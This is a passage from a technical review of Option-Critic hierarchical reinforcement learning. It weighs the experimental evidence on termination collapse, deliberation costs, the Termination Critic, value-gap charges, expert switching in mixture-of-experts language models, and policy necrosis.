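PPOC applies this rule to the actions inside each option. It trains the termination functions with the usual gradient plus a deliberation cost η, and the policy over options by policy gradient instead of deriving it from the critic. In the experiments, simulated robots had to learn to move by controlling their joints. Klissarov and colleagues compared an agent with two options to PPO without options, using 12 random seeds and a million steps per run.

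The agent with options learned faster and scored higher on most tasks. The clearest result came from a task with slippery blocks in the path of a one-legged hopping robot. An agent needs a score of about 1,200 to get past a block, and only the agent with options reached that score.

On the standard tasks, however, the agent used one option only to build up speed at the start of each episode. It ran a single policy for nearly all of the episode, much as PPO does. Klissarov and colleagues also divided the reward by 10 for the agent with options alone, to keep its termination updates stable, and the scale of the reward can affect how well such methods learn. The block task is better evidence for options because the agent used both, but it is a single environment that the researchers modified for the purpose.

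#### Robot navigation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) reports much larger gains in speed. Johnson and Weitzenfeld trained a simulated robot to cross three mazes from the south-west corner to the north-east. The robot could move in eight directions, and received a large penalty for hitting a wall, a small penalty for every other step and a reward at the goal. They ran PPO and Option-Critic with four options five times each, and counted the steps until the robot's path stopped improving.

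| Maze | PPO, steps to converge | Option-Critic, steps to converge | p-value | PPO, path length | Option-Critic, path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several small obstacles | 49,191 | 44,886 | 0.45 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| One large obstacle | 68,684 | 42,028 | 0.048 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Four rooms | 459,397 | 175,056 | 0.036 | 29.4 | 31.8 |

Option-Critic's advantage grew as the mazes got harder, and its network was about fifty times smaller. But its final paths were longer in all three mazes, by 25 per cent in the one with the large obstacle. With five runs per method, p-values just under 0.05 are weak support.

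The two methods differed in more than their use of options. Option-Critic's critic reused a store of 10,000 past steps, whereas PPO normally discards its data after a few passes. PPO did not explore enough to converge, so Johnson and Weitzenfeld made it take random actions at a rate that fell during training. They also tried three smaller PPO networks, all of which were slower. But even the smallest had nearly thirteen times as many parameters as Option-Critic's network.

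Johnson and Weitzenfeld attribute the faster learning to sub-goals that break the task into parts, but one of their experiments makes this hard to believe. They varied the termination margin in the four rooms from 0 to 0.1. Learning converged fastest with no margin, in about 92,000 steps, when the average option lasted 1.03 steps. A margin of 0.05 raised the average option length to 8.7 steps and the convergence time to about 240,000 steps. At 0.08, options lasted 45 steps on average, and learning took about 500,000 steps, the limit for a run.

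In support of their explanation, they found that Option-Critic took about 118,000 steps with learned terminations and 173,000 when options were forced to end at every step. But its average in the four rooms, with what appear to be the same settings, ranged from 113,000 to 175,000 across their four experiments, so this gap may mean little. They also tried ending options only at hand-picked places, mainly the doorways, and convergence took about twice as long as with learned terminations. They think frequent switching helps the robot explore, because it tries several options in the same place. Better exploration seems the more likely source of the speed, and it doesn't require options that last.

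The evidence that options speed up learning on a single task is weak. Agents with options have beaten agents without them several times, but the agents also differed in other ways.

### Recovering after a change

The four-rooms experiment mainly tested how quickly agents recover from a change in the task. After 1,000 episodes, Bacon and colleagues moved the goal to a random cell in the lower-right room without resetting the agents. Option-Critic returned to short paths sooner than the actor-critic or SARSA. Their proposed explanation is that some of the behavior stored in the options, such as how to get to a doorway, stays useful wherever the goal is.

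With 350 runs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the change was mild, because the old goal was the east doorway and the new goal was always in the lower-right room, which that doorway opens into. The paper plots the result as a curve and gives no figure for the size of the gap. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the method was responsible. Having several policies to choose from could help an agent even if each option lasted only one step.

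The newest evidence compares versions of Option-Critic with one another. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, start from the problem that a fixed charge for ending an option can keep an agent committed to a behaviour that no longer works. Their agent learns a charge that depends on the state. Its target is the amount by which the running option's value exceeds that of the best alternative, or zero if another option is at least as good:

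max{0, Q_Ω(s,ω) − max_ω̄≠ω Q_Ω(s,ω̄)}

Ammoura and colleagues trained agents on Pinball for 250 episodes, then for another 250 with the target moved. In the first ten episodes after the move, agents with a learned charge reached the target 52 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for agents with a fixed charge, averaged over ten seeds. They call their conclusions descriptive.

A gap that large suggests that the rule for ending options strongly affects recovery, and that making options persist can hinder it. The gap doesn't show whether an agent with options recovers faster than one without. The main evidence on that question is still the four-rooms result, which is probably real but comes from a grid of about a hundred cells and one kind of change.

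### Behaviours a person can interpret

The only evidence that learned options make sense to people is a set of examples. In the four rooms, Bacon and colleagues plotted termination probabilities for an agent with four options and found that the options were more likely to end near doorways, where a person would end them. In Pinball, they noticed that the agent consistently used one option near the target. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included the "up" button and the other for sequences that included "down".

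The hopping robot is perhaps the easiest case to interpret. In videos, Klissarov and colleagues saw it use one option to hop along open ground and both options to get over a block.

These observations are encouraging, but the researchers made them after training and chose which ones to report. None of the researchers asked people to predict what an option would do next, or checked whether a second training run produced options with the same meaning. The Seaquest agent that was easy to interpret had two options, while the one that beat DQN had eight. Some learned options are not readable. Johnson and Weitzenfeld found that on parts of their robot's path, the option changed at every step or every few steps, and they counted these as poor sub-goals.

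An overseer who wants to forbid a dangerous option needs to know what each option will do in situations nobody has examined. Examples picked from successful runs can't show that, so this claim has the weakest support of the three.

### Switching experts in a language model

In the games and mazes, long options have no value of their own, because an agent loses nothing by choosing again at every step. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applies Option-Critic to a setting where the agent does lose something by switching.

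Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for every token (a word or part of a word), so the model can be very large but do little computation per token. But the router's choice changes almost constantly. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 such layers, 32 experts in each and four active at a time, the active set changed on about 95 per cent of tokens. If the experts don't all fit in the graphics processor's memory, the system has to keep fetching them from slower memory.

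Shen and Henderson let an option be a set of experts that a layer may use, for example 16 of the 32. The pieces of Option-Critic then correspond to parts of the model as follows:

- the state is the layer's internal representation of the text so far;
- the primitive action is the next token, and the intra-option policy is the model's distribution over next tokens when the router may use only the allowed experts;
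- the termination function is a small added network that decides, at each token, whether to replace the set;
- the policy over options is another added network that picks the new set.

There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 experts from 32, so the agent can't keep a separate policy for each option the way it did with four or eight options. Instead, the added networks take as input a description of the current set of experts, built from a learned vector for each expert.

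The reward measures how closely the altered model follows the original. For each token a, it is

r = log p_original(a) − log p_altered(a)

This has its highest average, zero, when the two models assign the same probabilities. The termination update includes a deliberation cost η, so a layer switches sets only if the current set is worse than a fresh choice by more than η. Shen and Henderson trained these controllers together with small adjustments to the model's weights. They then tested the model on 200 questions each from the benchmarks MATH (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU).

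| Allowed experts per layer | η | MATH, % correct | MMLU, % correct | MMMLU, % correct | Switch rate per layer, % of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (original model) | – | 71.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 | 55–59 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 64.0 | 72.5 | 59.5 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 55.0 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 27.5 | 48.5 | 39.0 | 9 |

The original model's switch rate in the table is lower than 95 per cent because it counts a switch only when the router selects an expert outside a retained set of 16.

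With 16 experts and the lowest switching penalty, the model switched less than a tenth as often and kept about 90 per cent of its accuracy. Each score has a margin of error of six or seven points, but the loss appears on all three benchmarks. Higher penalties reduced switching only a little further and lowered accuracy much more. With eight experts, the model lost more than half of its score on MATH.

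Shen and Henderson estimate that holding 16 experts per layer would cut the memory needed by about 37 per cent, and holding eight by 55 per cent, but they didn't build a system that loads experts this way. One obstacle is that the layers switch experts at different times. If 24 layers each switched experts at 4 per cent of tokens, independently, at least one layer would need new experts at about 62 per cent of tokens. Shen and Henderson acknowledge that switching all the layers together would be more practical, though much harder to learn.

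It is also unclear how much of the retained accuracy comes from learning when to switch. The best alternative that kept a fixed set of 16 experts scored 53.5 on MATH and 55.5 on MMLU, well below the learned controller. But Shen and Henderson trained their own model to imitate the original and didn't retrain the models with fixed sets. They leave a comparison with retrained fixed-set models to future work, and they report only one training run for each setting.

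## Why do learned options end after one step, and what prevents it?

Option-Critic's termination functions tend to drift towards 1 during training, until every option stops after a single action, a problem called termination collapse. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, trained agents on four Atari games without correcting for it, and the average termination probability soon reached 100 per cent. Such an agent still has several policies, but it chooses among them at every step, so it loses the lasting behaviours that were supposed to speed up planning and help an observer follow what it was doing.

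### Why the gradient shortens options

The termination gradient raises β_ω(s) when the running option has a negative advantage and lowers it when the advantage is positive. The advantage is relative to V_Ω, so how the agent computes V_Ω affects whether β_ω(s) rises or falls.

Suppose option 1 is worth 6.8 in some state and option 2 is worth 7. If the policy over options always picks the best option, V_Ω is 7. Option 1 then has an advantage of −0.2, so it becomes more likely to stop. Option 2 has an advantage of 0, so its termination probability β doesn't change. No option can be worth more than the best one, so no advantage is ever positive, and the updates can raise β but never lower it.

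Because value estimates are noisy, this also shortens options that are no worse than the others. Suppose the two options are worth the same but their estimates fluctuate. About half the time option 1 looks worse and its β rises, and the rest of the time it looks better and its β doesn't change. The increases add up, and the same happens to option 2, so both eventually stop at every step. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, also name noise in the value estimates as a cause of collapse.

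Exploration changes the numbers. If the agent picks the best option 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, V_Ω is an average:

V_Ω = 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 6.8 = 6.99

Stopping would now risk a random pick of the worse option, so option 2 has an advantage of +0.01 and its β can fall. But option 1 has an advantage of −0.19, so the push towards stopping is 19 times as strong as the push towards continuing. The two pushes are equal only if the agent picks each option half the time, which makes V_Ω 6.9 and the advantages −0.1 and +0.1. Most agents explore much less than that. In Pinball, for example, Bacon and colleagues used a random pick only 1 per cent of the time. The tabular version of Option-Critic that Liu and Jing studied uses the best option's value for V_Ω even though the agent explores, so its updates can raise β but never lower it.

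An agent that ends its option at every step can always pick the same option again, and the task reward doesn't penalize this. Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP. To make options last, a designer has to add something to the task reward or train the termination functions on a different objective.

### A margin on the advantage

Bacon and colleagues added a small margin, 0.01, to the advantage in the termination update. In the example, this would change the signal for option 1 from −0.2 to −0.19, and the option would still end. A margin of 0.5 would change it to +0.3, and the option would continue. The small margin does give a positive signal to the best option and to any option within 0.01 of it, so the β of these options can fall again instead of only rising. Mann, Mankowitz and Mannor had used a similar term in 2014, in a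 planning method that interrupts options.

A margin also makes the agent keep worse options. With a margin of 0.5, it tends to keep any option that is less than 0.5 worse than a fresh choice, and it is slower to leave an option that has become harmful. How much 0.5 matters depends on the rewards. In the four rooms, where the goal is worth 1, it would be half the goal's reward, while in a game with scores in the thousands it would hardly matter. Longer options may not help learning, either. In Johnson and Weitzenfeld's maze, the margins that lengthened the robot's options also slowed its learning.

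### Charging the agent for each choice

Harb and colleagues justified the margin with bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that one should judge a decision-maker by how well it uses limited time and computing power. Choosing an option can take a lot of computation, for example if the agent simulates what each one would lead to, but following an option already chosen takes little. They therefore penalize the agent by η, the deliberation cost, whenever an option ends, even if the agent then picks the same option again.

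Long options spread this charge over more steps. If an option continues with the same probability κ in every state, the average charge per step is

(1 − γκ) η

With γ = 0.99, the penalty per step is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that continues with probability 0.9.

Harb and colleagues first framed the problem as maximising the return while keeping the expected total penalty for ending options below a limit k. Solving this constrained problem exactly takes a lot of computation and doesn't suit learning from experience, so they used a fixed penalty η and maximised the return minus η times the expected discounted number of terminations. This discourages termination but doesn't guarantee any particular limit on it.

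The charge turns out to act as a margin. When the agent arrives in s′ with option ω running, it expects to pay β_ω(s′)η, so the value upon arrival becomes

U(ω,s′) = Q_Ω(s′,ω) − β_ω(s′) [A_Ω(s′,ω) + η]

The derivative with respect to β is −(A_Ω + η). This is the ordinary termination signal with η added to the advantage, so a deliberation cost of 0.5 would keep option 1 running in the example, just as a margin of 0.5 does.

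The charge for stopping an option has two versions, which differ in how far ahead the agent counts its charges. Harb and colleagues give the charges their own discount factor, λ. With λ = 0, only the charge for stopping now matters, and the critic learns its values from the task reward alone. This is the margin that Bacon and colleagues used. With λ = γ, the agent subtracts every charge from its reward, so the option values include all future charges. An option that runs for a long time is then worth more than one that earns the same reward but stops soon. Only this version can lead an agent to accept a charge now to avoid several later.

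#### The A2OC algorithm

Harb and colleagues built the deliberation cost into a new deep-learning version of Option-Critic, the asynchronous advantage option-critic (A2OC). A2OC replaces the first Atari agent's experience replay with the approach of A3C, a 2016 method that runs many copies of an agent at once. With 16 copies in different parts of the game, the newest data are varied enough to train the whole network. Each copy repeats the following cycle:

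1. It follows its current option and picks a new one whenever that option ends. If λ = γ, it also subtracts η from the reward after each ending.
2. It pauses after a maximum number of steps, or earlier if an option ends once a minimum number has passed.
3. It works backwards through those steps to compute the return G from each one, starting from V_Ω in the last state.
4. It moves Q_Ω(s,ω) towards G, makes the action taken more likely in proportion to G − Q_Ω(s,ω), and changes the termination function in proportion to −(Q_Ω − V_Ω + η).
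5. It adds its changes to the network that all the copies share.

The agents trained for up to 80 million frames per game. Their final scores were as follows.

| Agent | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, no options | 284 | 6,723 | 552 | 28,766 |
| A2OC, no deliberation cost | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.010 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| λ = 0, η = 0.020 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
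| λ = 0, η = 0.030 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.005 | 323 | 3,200 | 407 | 0 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.010 | 421 | 700 | 182 | 13,835 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.015 | 650 | 3,500 | 416 | 14,275 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.020 | 285 | 6,800 | 383 | 13,970 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.025 | 777 | 8,700 | 414 | 13,630 |
| λ = γ, η = 0.030 | 567 | 2,450 | 392 | 19,745 |

With λ = 0, a switching penalty (η) of 0.01 or 0.02 scored higher than no penalty in all four games, by a wide margin in Asterix and Hero. The version that also counts future penalties had erratic scores. Its Asterix score went from 3,200 to 700, then up to 8,700 and back to 2,450 as η rose in small steps. The table has one score per setting, so some of this is probably variation between training runs. A2OC's best setting for each game beat A3C in two of the four games, but picking the best of ten settings favours A2OC, and the A3C scores come from different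 starting positions.

The deliberation cost lengthened options. Average termination probabilities fell as η rose, though by different amounts in each game because the returns differ in size. The clearest example is Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The agent chose a new option at every step without the deliberation cost, but with it, the agent kept the same option along whole stretches of path and mostly ended it at intersections, where it had to choose a direction.

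The main difficulty is choosing the penalty η. Klissarov and colleagues used the same penalty for their simulated robots and found that performance did not rise in proportion to it. They attributed this to the scale of the returns, which differs between tasks and changes as the agent improves. A value that suits the start of training may therefore not suit the end. They suggested learning η instead of fixing it.

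### Ending where the outcome is predictable

Harutyunyan and colleagues also found that the deliberation cost's effect depends heavily on its value. Their method, the Termination Critic, uses the task reward to train only the intra-option policies. It trains the termination functions to make options end in predictable places. They reason that abstractions are useful because they compress information. An option that always ends at the east doorway, for example, is easier to describe and plan with than one that might end anywhere.

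They measure predictability by the entropy of the state in which an option ends:

H = −Σ_f P_ω(f) log P_ω(f)

P_ω(f) is the probability that option ω ends in state f, averaged over the states in which the agent starts it. An option that always ends in one doorway has an entropy H of 0, while one that ends equally often in four cells has an entropy of about 1.4. Training adjusts the termination functions to reduce H.

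Averaging over starting states prevents collapse. An option that stops after one step has a predictable outcome from any given cell, because it ends in an adjacent one. But if the agent starts the option all over the grid, its final cells are just as spread out. In a four-rooms grid with 104 cells, the entropy of those final cells could be as high as 4.6 nats.

To train β on this objective, the agent needs to know how a change in β at one state affects where the option ends. It learns a model, P_ω(f|s), of the chance that the option ends in f if it is now in s:

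P_ω(f|s) = β_ω(s) I(f=s) + (1 − β_ω(s)) Σ_s′ p_ω(s′|s) P_ω(f|s′)

Here p_ω(s′|s) is the chance that the option's policy moves the agent from s to s′. The option either stops in s, so that f is s, or moves the agent to s′, where it again either stops or continues. This recursion has the form of a Bellman equation, so the agent can learn the model by temporal differences, as it learns values. The model is the "critic" in the method's name.

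Harutyunyan and colleagues then differentiate the model with respect to β. To make an option more likely to end in a doorway, β should rise at the doorway and fall in every state from which the option could still reach it. Combining this with the entropy gives an update for each state s on a path that began in s₀ and ended in f. If β is a logistic function of a stored number z, the change in z is proportional to

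β_ω(s) [ log P_ω(s) − log P_ω(f) + 1 − P_ω(f|s₀) P_ω(s) / (P_ω(f) P_ω(s|s₀)) ]

Suppose an option ends in the doorway 60 per cent of the time and in a certain cell 5 per cent of the time. If the agent passes through that cell and ends in the doorway, the difference of logarithms is log(0.05/0.60), or about −2.5, so the option becomes less likely to stop in the cell. The remaining terms correct for where the path began and cancel if the starting point makes no difference. At the final state f, the whole expression is zero. To let β rise there, the agent subtracts the option's average update from each update.

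An option that always ends in the same state has an entropy of zero, even if that state is useless. In a test with three states, the update settled on the one the option visited most, unless β started too low there. An option that never ended would be a trivial solution, since it would have no end states to spread out. This didn't happen in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues say that ruling it out in general is still an open problem. The termination functions also don't depend on the reward, so an agent may keep following an option that is no longer worthwhile.

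Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the Termination Critic with A2OC in the four rooms, with images of the maze as input and a goal that moved among eight places every 20 episodes. The A2OC options tended to stop everywhere or nowhere, even with a deliberation cost. The Termination Critic's options stopped in small regions, though not always in a single one, and the agent learned faster throughout. The plots average over all the settings tried, including poor choices of η, so they show that the Termination Critic needs less tuning, but they don't show whether it would beat a well-tuned A2OC.

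Harutyunyan and colleagues ran a separate test that supported the claim about planning. They built sets of four options that varied in how predictably they ended, added the primitive actions, and ran ten sweeps of value iteration for every possible goal. Sets with more predictable endings generally gave better plans. The options learned by A2OC were only slightly better than primitive actions alone, while those from the Termination Critic did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at random goals.

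Two 2020 papers also use a separate termination objective, but aim for diverse options. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* replaces the model of end states with an estimate of which option was running, given where it started and ended. This estimate is practical in more environments. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* trains options to end in states where they would behave differently from one another. It argues that termination based on return favors only the best option in each state, so the others get too little training and one option can end up performing the whole task.

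### Setting the charge by what the agent would lose

Ammoura and colleagues kept the deliberation cost but replaced the constant η with a learned function C(s,ω), so the charge can differ between states and options. The obvious way to learn C would be to adjust it, like everything else, to maximise the return. But the return with charges is

J_C = J₀ − E[Σ_t γᵗ β_{t+1} C(s_{t+1},ω_t)]

where J₀ is the return from the task alone and β_{t+1} is the probability that the option stops on arrival. If the policies and termination functions are held fixed, C affects only the second term. The charge can't be negative, so the highest possible J_C is J₀, and the agent reaches it by setting the charge to zero wherever an option might stop. An agent that sets its own fee by gradient ascent will abolish the fee.

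So C needs a target of its own. Ammoura and colleagues use the value gap: the amount by which the running option beats the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. The agent fits C to this target by ordinary regression and treats the target as a constant while doing so. The termination signal is then

C(s,ω) + γ A_Ω(s,ω)

with the option stopping more often when this is negative. In the example, suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent chooses greedily. If option 2 is running, the gap is 0.2 and the advantage is 0, so the signal is +0.2 and the option continues. If option 1 is running, the gap is 0 and the advantage is −0.2, so the signal is about −0.2 and the option ends. A fixed margin of 0.5 would have kept both options going.

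The value gap also keeps noise in the value estimates from causing collapse. When the estimates for two equally good options fluctuate, each option is pushed to continue when it is ahead about as strongly as it is pushed to stop when it is behind, so β doesn't drift steadily in either direction. But the agent depends on the critic to rank the options correctly, and C takes time to catch up when values change. Ammoura and colleagues have no proof that the critic and the charge converge when they are learned together, since each is part of the other's target.

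They trained four options in the four rooms for 5,000 episodes and then tested each agent on random starts and goals, with ten seeds per method. Besides fixed penalties, they tried a penalty that Leal and colleagues proposed in 2025, which shrinks the longer an option has been running. Every agent reached the goal every time, but their paths differed.

| Charge for stopping | Steps to the goal (± standard deviation) | Average option length in steps |
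|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Based on duration | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 27.3 |
| Based on the value gap | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 3.0 |

The agents with the longest options also took by far the longest paths, so longer options were not a benefit in themselves. The agents with the shortest paths had options that lasted only three steps.

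After the target moved in Pinball, the early success rate was 52 per cent with the value gap, 18 per cent with a fixed charge and 15 per cent with the charge based on duration. The first two rates varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points. The low mean and large spread for the fixed charge suggest that one or two of those agents adapted at once and most of the others failed completely at first. With ten seeds each, the difference of 34 points is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but its size is very uncertain. All thirty agents eventually recovered. When the obstacles moved instead, early success was 100 per cent with the value gap and 87 per cent with the fixed charge.

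The cause is uncertain for two reasons. First, the value-gap agents already succeeded more often before the change, at 99 per cent against 93 per cent, so they may simply have been better at the task. Second, the fixed charge in Pinball was only 0.02, while each push of the ball gives a reward of −5 and reaching the target gives 10,000. If the agents learned from rewards on that scale, the charge was negligible, and the comparison would be weak evidence about whether a large fixed charge stops agents from adapting, which was the problem Ammoura and colleagues set out to solve.

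### Does learning when to stop help at all?

All these remedies are based on the assumption that options which last are better than options which don't. Liu and Jing tested this for the original rule by comparing Option-Critic with an otherwise identical agent whose options end at every step (β is always 1). If Option-Critic works because its options last, this agent should do much worse.

Liu and Jing also changed how they measured performance, because a training curve mixes what an agent has learned with how randomly it acts while learning. They copied each agent's parameters at a checkpoint, froze them, and switched off any exploration inside the options. They still made 10 per cent of the choices between options at random, but averaged over these choices exactly. Since the four rooms are small and their dynamics are known, they could calculate the expected number of steps to the goal,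 up to a limit of 1,000, from each of the other 103 cells. The only randomness left was in training, and they compared the two kinds of agent over 350 matched seeds.

Each move in this test carried a penalty of 1, so the best policy took the shortest path. The results below are averaged over five versions of the grid with different random disturbances.

| Options | Learned termination, expected steps | Ending at every step, expected steps | Difference (95% interval) |
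|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | −0.7 (−2.6 to 1.2) |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | −0.9 (−7.9 to 6.2) |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | −7.2 (−21.3 to 7.0) |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | −5.1 (−12.8 to 2.6) |

Both agents improved about eightfold as the number of options grew, with no detectable difference between them. In this task, the benefit of having more options did not come from making them last longer.

#### Why the learned rule may add nothing

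Liu and Jing explain this with a short proof. The termination gradient pushes the agent toward a rule that stops the running option unless it is worth more than a fresh choice. Suppose the agent uses the same value estimates to choose options and to decide when to stop, and the value of a fresh choice, V_Ω, is the value of the best option. Then no running option can be worth more than V_Ω, so the rule stops at every step and the agent behaves exactly like one whose β is fixed at 1. Liu and Jing call such a rule vacuous. How the rule handles ties hardly matters, because an agent that stops while running the best option would pick it again.

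The rule can also do harm when the agent explores. Many agents add a bonus to the estimated value of anything they have rarely tried, so that they try it again. Liu and Jing consider an agent that uses the bonus to choose options but not to decide when to end them. Their example has a good option, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and a bad option, which always gives a reward of 1/2. Each option has two actions, and the agent tries each action once.

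With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give no reward. Its estimated value is then 0, and that of the bad option is 1/2. The bonus for the good option grows until the agent would choose it, but the agent can't choose again until the bad option stops. The learned stopping rule ignores the bonus, so it never stops the bad option, and the agent loses 1/4 per step forever. Averaged over all outcomes, its total loss compared with the best option, called regret, is at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps. An agent that stops at every step has a regret of at most 64 ln T + 2.2. After a million steps, the regret is at least 15,600 with the learned rule and at most about 890 when the agent stops at every step.

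Sutton and his co-authors proved that interrupting an option whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing improves the agent's performance. Their theorem assumes exact values and a fixed policy over options, but in this example the values are wrong and the rule prevents the agent from correcting them. The example is a worst case, because a real termination function is a probability that never quite reaches 0, so a real agent would eventually end the option. Liu and Jing also give a case where the learned rule does better, because the running option really is the best and the control keeps wasting steps checking the other one.

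#### The results during training

Liu and Jing also compared the two agents in the original version of the task, where the only reward is at the goal. They used the older measure, the average number of steps over the last 100 training episodes. They ran both the tabular agents and neural-network agents that move through a continuous version of the maze. The table gives the difference in steps as a percentage of the control's steps, so a negative number means learned termination was better.

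| Environment | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, no disturbance | −23.8 | +0.7 | +11.1 |
| Tabular, slips 1/3 of the time | −11.6 | −0.9 | +29.9 |
| Tabular, slips 1/2 of the time | −18.8 | +4.8 | +37.0 |
| Tabular, random jumps 1/3 of the time | −20.0 | +1.8 | +29.9 |
| Tabular, random jumps 1/2 of the time | −14.6 | +5.0 | +20.6 |
| Neural, agent controls position | +5.3 | +0.3 | −29.0 |
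| Neural, agent controls acceleration | −1.0 | +0.2 | +16.4 |

In the tabular tests, learned termination performed 12 to 24 per cent better with two options and 11 to 37 per cent worse with eight, and all ten intervals exclude zero. The neural results are inconclusive. With eight options, the intervals run from −59 to +20 per cent in one environment and −18 to +65 per cent in the other.

Liu and Jing suggest that a rule that blocks exploration hurts an agent with eight options more because it has more to explore. This explains the losses better than the wins. If the rule could only be useless or harmful, an agent with two options should at best have tied, but it won in all five tabular environments. This may be because blocking exploration sometimes helps, as it does in one of their own examples. Either way, their claim that a termination function trained on return "has no room in which to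 help" is too strong. The frozen test found no difference with two options or with eight, so the effects may come mostly from how agents behave while they are still learning. But the two tests also used different rewards, which could be the cause instead.

Another reason not to generalise too far from the tabular tests is that most of their options suffered from policy necrosis, meaning that in many states they were permanently stuck on a wrong action. An agent is unlikely to benefit from continuing with such an option.

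### Weighing the two results from 2026

Ammoura and colleagues report that a better rule for ending options helps, while Liu and Jing find that learning when to end them gives no reliable benefit. These findings are compatible because they concern different termination rules. Liu and Jing's proofs cover only termination trained on the task return alone. They regard deliberation costs and the Termination Critic as stopgaps, but say both change the objective and would need their own analysis. Their experiments also kept the goal in one place, while the Pinball result concerns how quickly an agent adapts when the goal moves.

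But the value-gap rule is closer to the vacuous case than it looks. If C matches its target exactly and the agent always chooses the best option, the agent continues the running option while it is the best and switches when another is better. It never stops where the charge is above zero, so the charges have no effect on its values. An agent with the same values that stopped at every step would run the same options. Any advantage of the value-gap rule must therefore come from the learning process, for example from fewer random choices or from charges that have not yet reached their targets.

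Running the always-stopping agent on Pinball and moving the target would settle this. Ammoura and colleagues did not run this control, and they also left the original Option-Critic out of the Pinball tests. On the present evidence, the always-stopping agent seems quite likely to recover as quickly as theirs, and if it did, lasting options would not be the reason for the 52 per cent.

Switching options adds no overhead in any of these tasks. It does in Shen and Henderson's language model, so the deliberation cost there represents real overhead, and a designer could in principle set η by measuring that overhead.

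## Why do options stop learning, duplicate one another or go unused?

Longer options don't help if their policies are bad. In Liu and Jing's four-rooms experiments, a typical option was permanently stuck on a wrong action in about half of the cells or more, a condition they call policy necrosis. Options that are still learning can also fail if one comes to perform the whole task and the others go unused, or if several become copies of one another.

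### One lucky sample can fix an action for good

In the tabular version of Option-Critic, the agent stores a number h, a preference, for every action in every state under every option. A softmax turns these preferences into probabilities:

π_ω(a|s) = exp(h(s,ω,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(h(s,ω,b)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in preference affect the agent's choice of action. At a high temperature, the agent picks all actions with almost equal probability. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the action with the highest preference. The original four-rooms agent used a temperature of 0.001.

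After taking action a, the agent computes the action's advantage within the option, A = Q_U(s,ω,a) − Q_Ω(s,ω), and changes the preferences as follows:

h(s,ω,a) ← h(s,ω,a) + α_θ A (1 − π_ω(a|s))

h(s,ω,b) ← h(s,ω,b) − α_θ A π_ω(b|s), for every other action b

If all four actions start equally likely, the gap between a and each of the others grows by α_θ A. The step size α_θ was 0.25 and the softmax divides the gap by 0.001, so the resulting gap is 250 times the advantage A.

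An advantage of 0.008 then raises the action's probability from 25 to 71 per cent, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to 99.9 per cent. These advantages are small, since being three steps closer to a goal worth 1 is worth about 0.03 when γ = 0.99. At a temperature of 1, an advantage of 0.032 would raise the probability to only 25.6 per cent.

Once an action is almost certain, the agent can hardly undo the choice. After an update with an advantage of 0.1, each of the other actions has a probability of about one in 70 billion, so the agent is very unlikely to try one in a training run of at most a million steps. Updates from the chosen action also shrink, because the factor 1 − π_ω(a|s) approaches 0. The action's advantage shrinks too, because Q_Ω averages over the option's actions and the option now almost always takes this one.

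The winning action is close to arbitrary, because the first advantages come from a critic trained on little or no reward. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that when rewards are rare, Option-Critic can do worse than methods that use subgoals, because the task reward is its only learning signal.

### Random actions repair the damage

To test this explanation, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes and then copied each one. They trained both versions for another 500 episodes, the original as before and the copy with random actions 10 per cent of the time. They compared the two with random actions switched off, so any difference had to come from what the agents had learned.

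With one option, the expected number of steps to the goal fell from 306.7 to 55.4, and it fell in all 350 runs. Most of the improvement came early. The copies went from 318.7 steps to 156.1 within ten episodes and 76.6 within a hundred.

In a separate experiment, the agents received a penalty of 1 per step instead of a reward at the goal. They took random actions either throughout training or never, and their options ended at every step. The table averages the results of both experiments over the five versions of the grid.

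| Options | Goal reward, no random actions: steps | Goal reward, random actions after episode 500: steps | Runs that improved | Step penalty, no random actions: steps | Step penalty, random actions throughout: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 of 350 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 of 350 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 of 350 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 of 350 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

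With the goal reward, one option with random actions did about as well as eight options without them. With the step penalty, the single option with random actions did far better than the eight without. In that experiment, once the agent explored, each additional option slowed the agent down.

### What the extra options were doing

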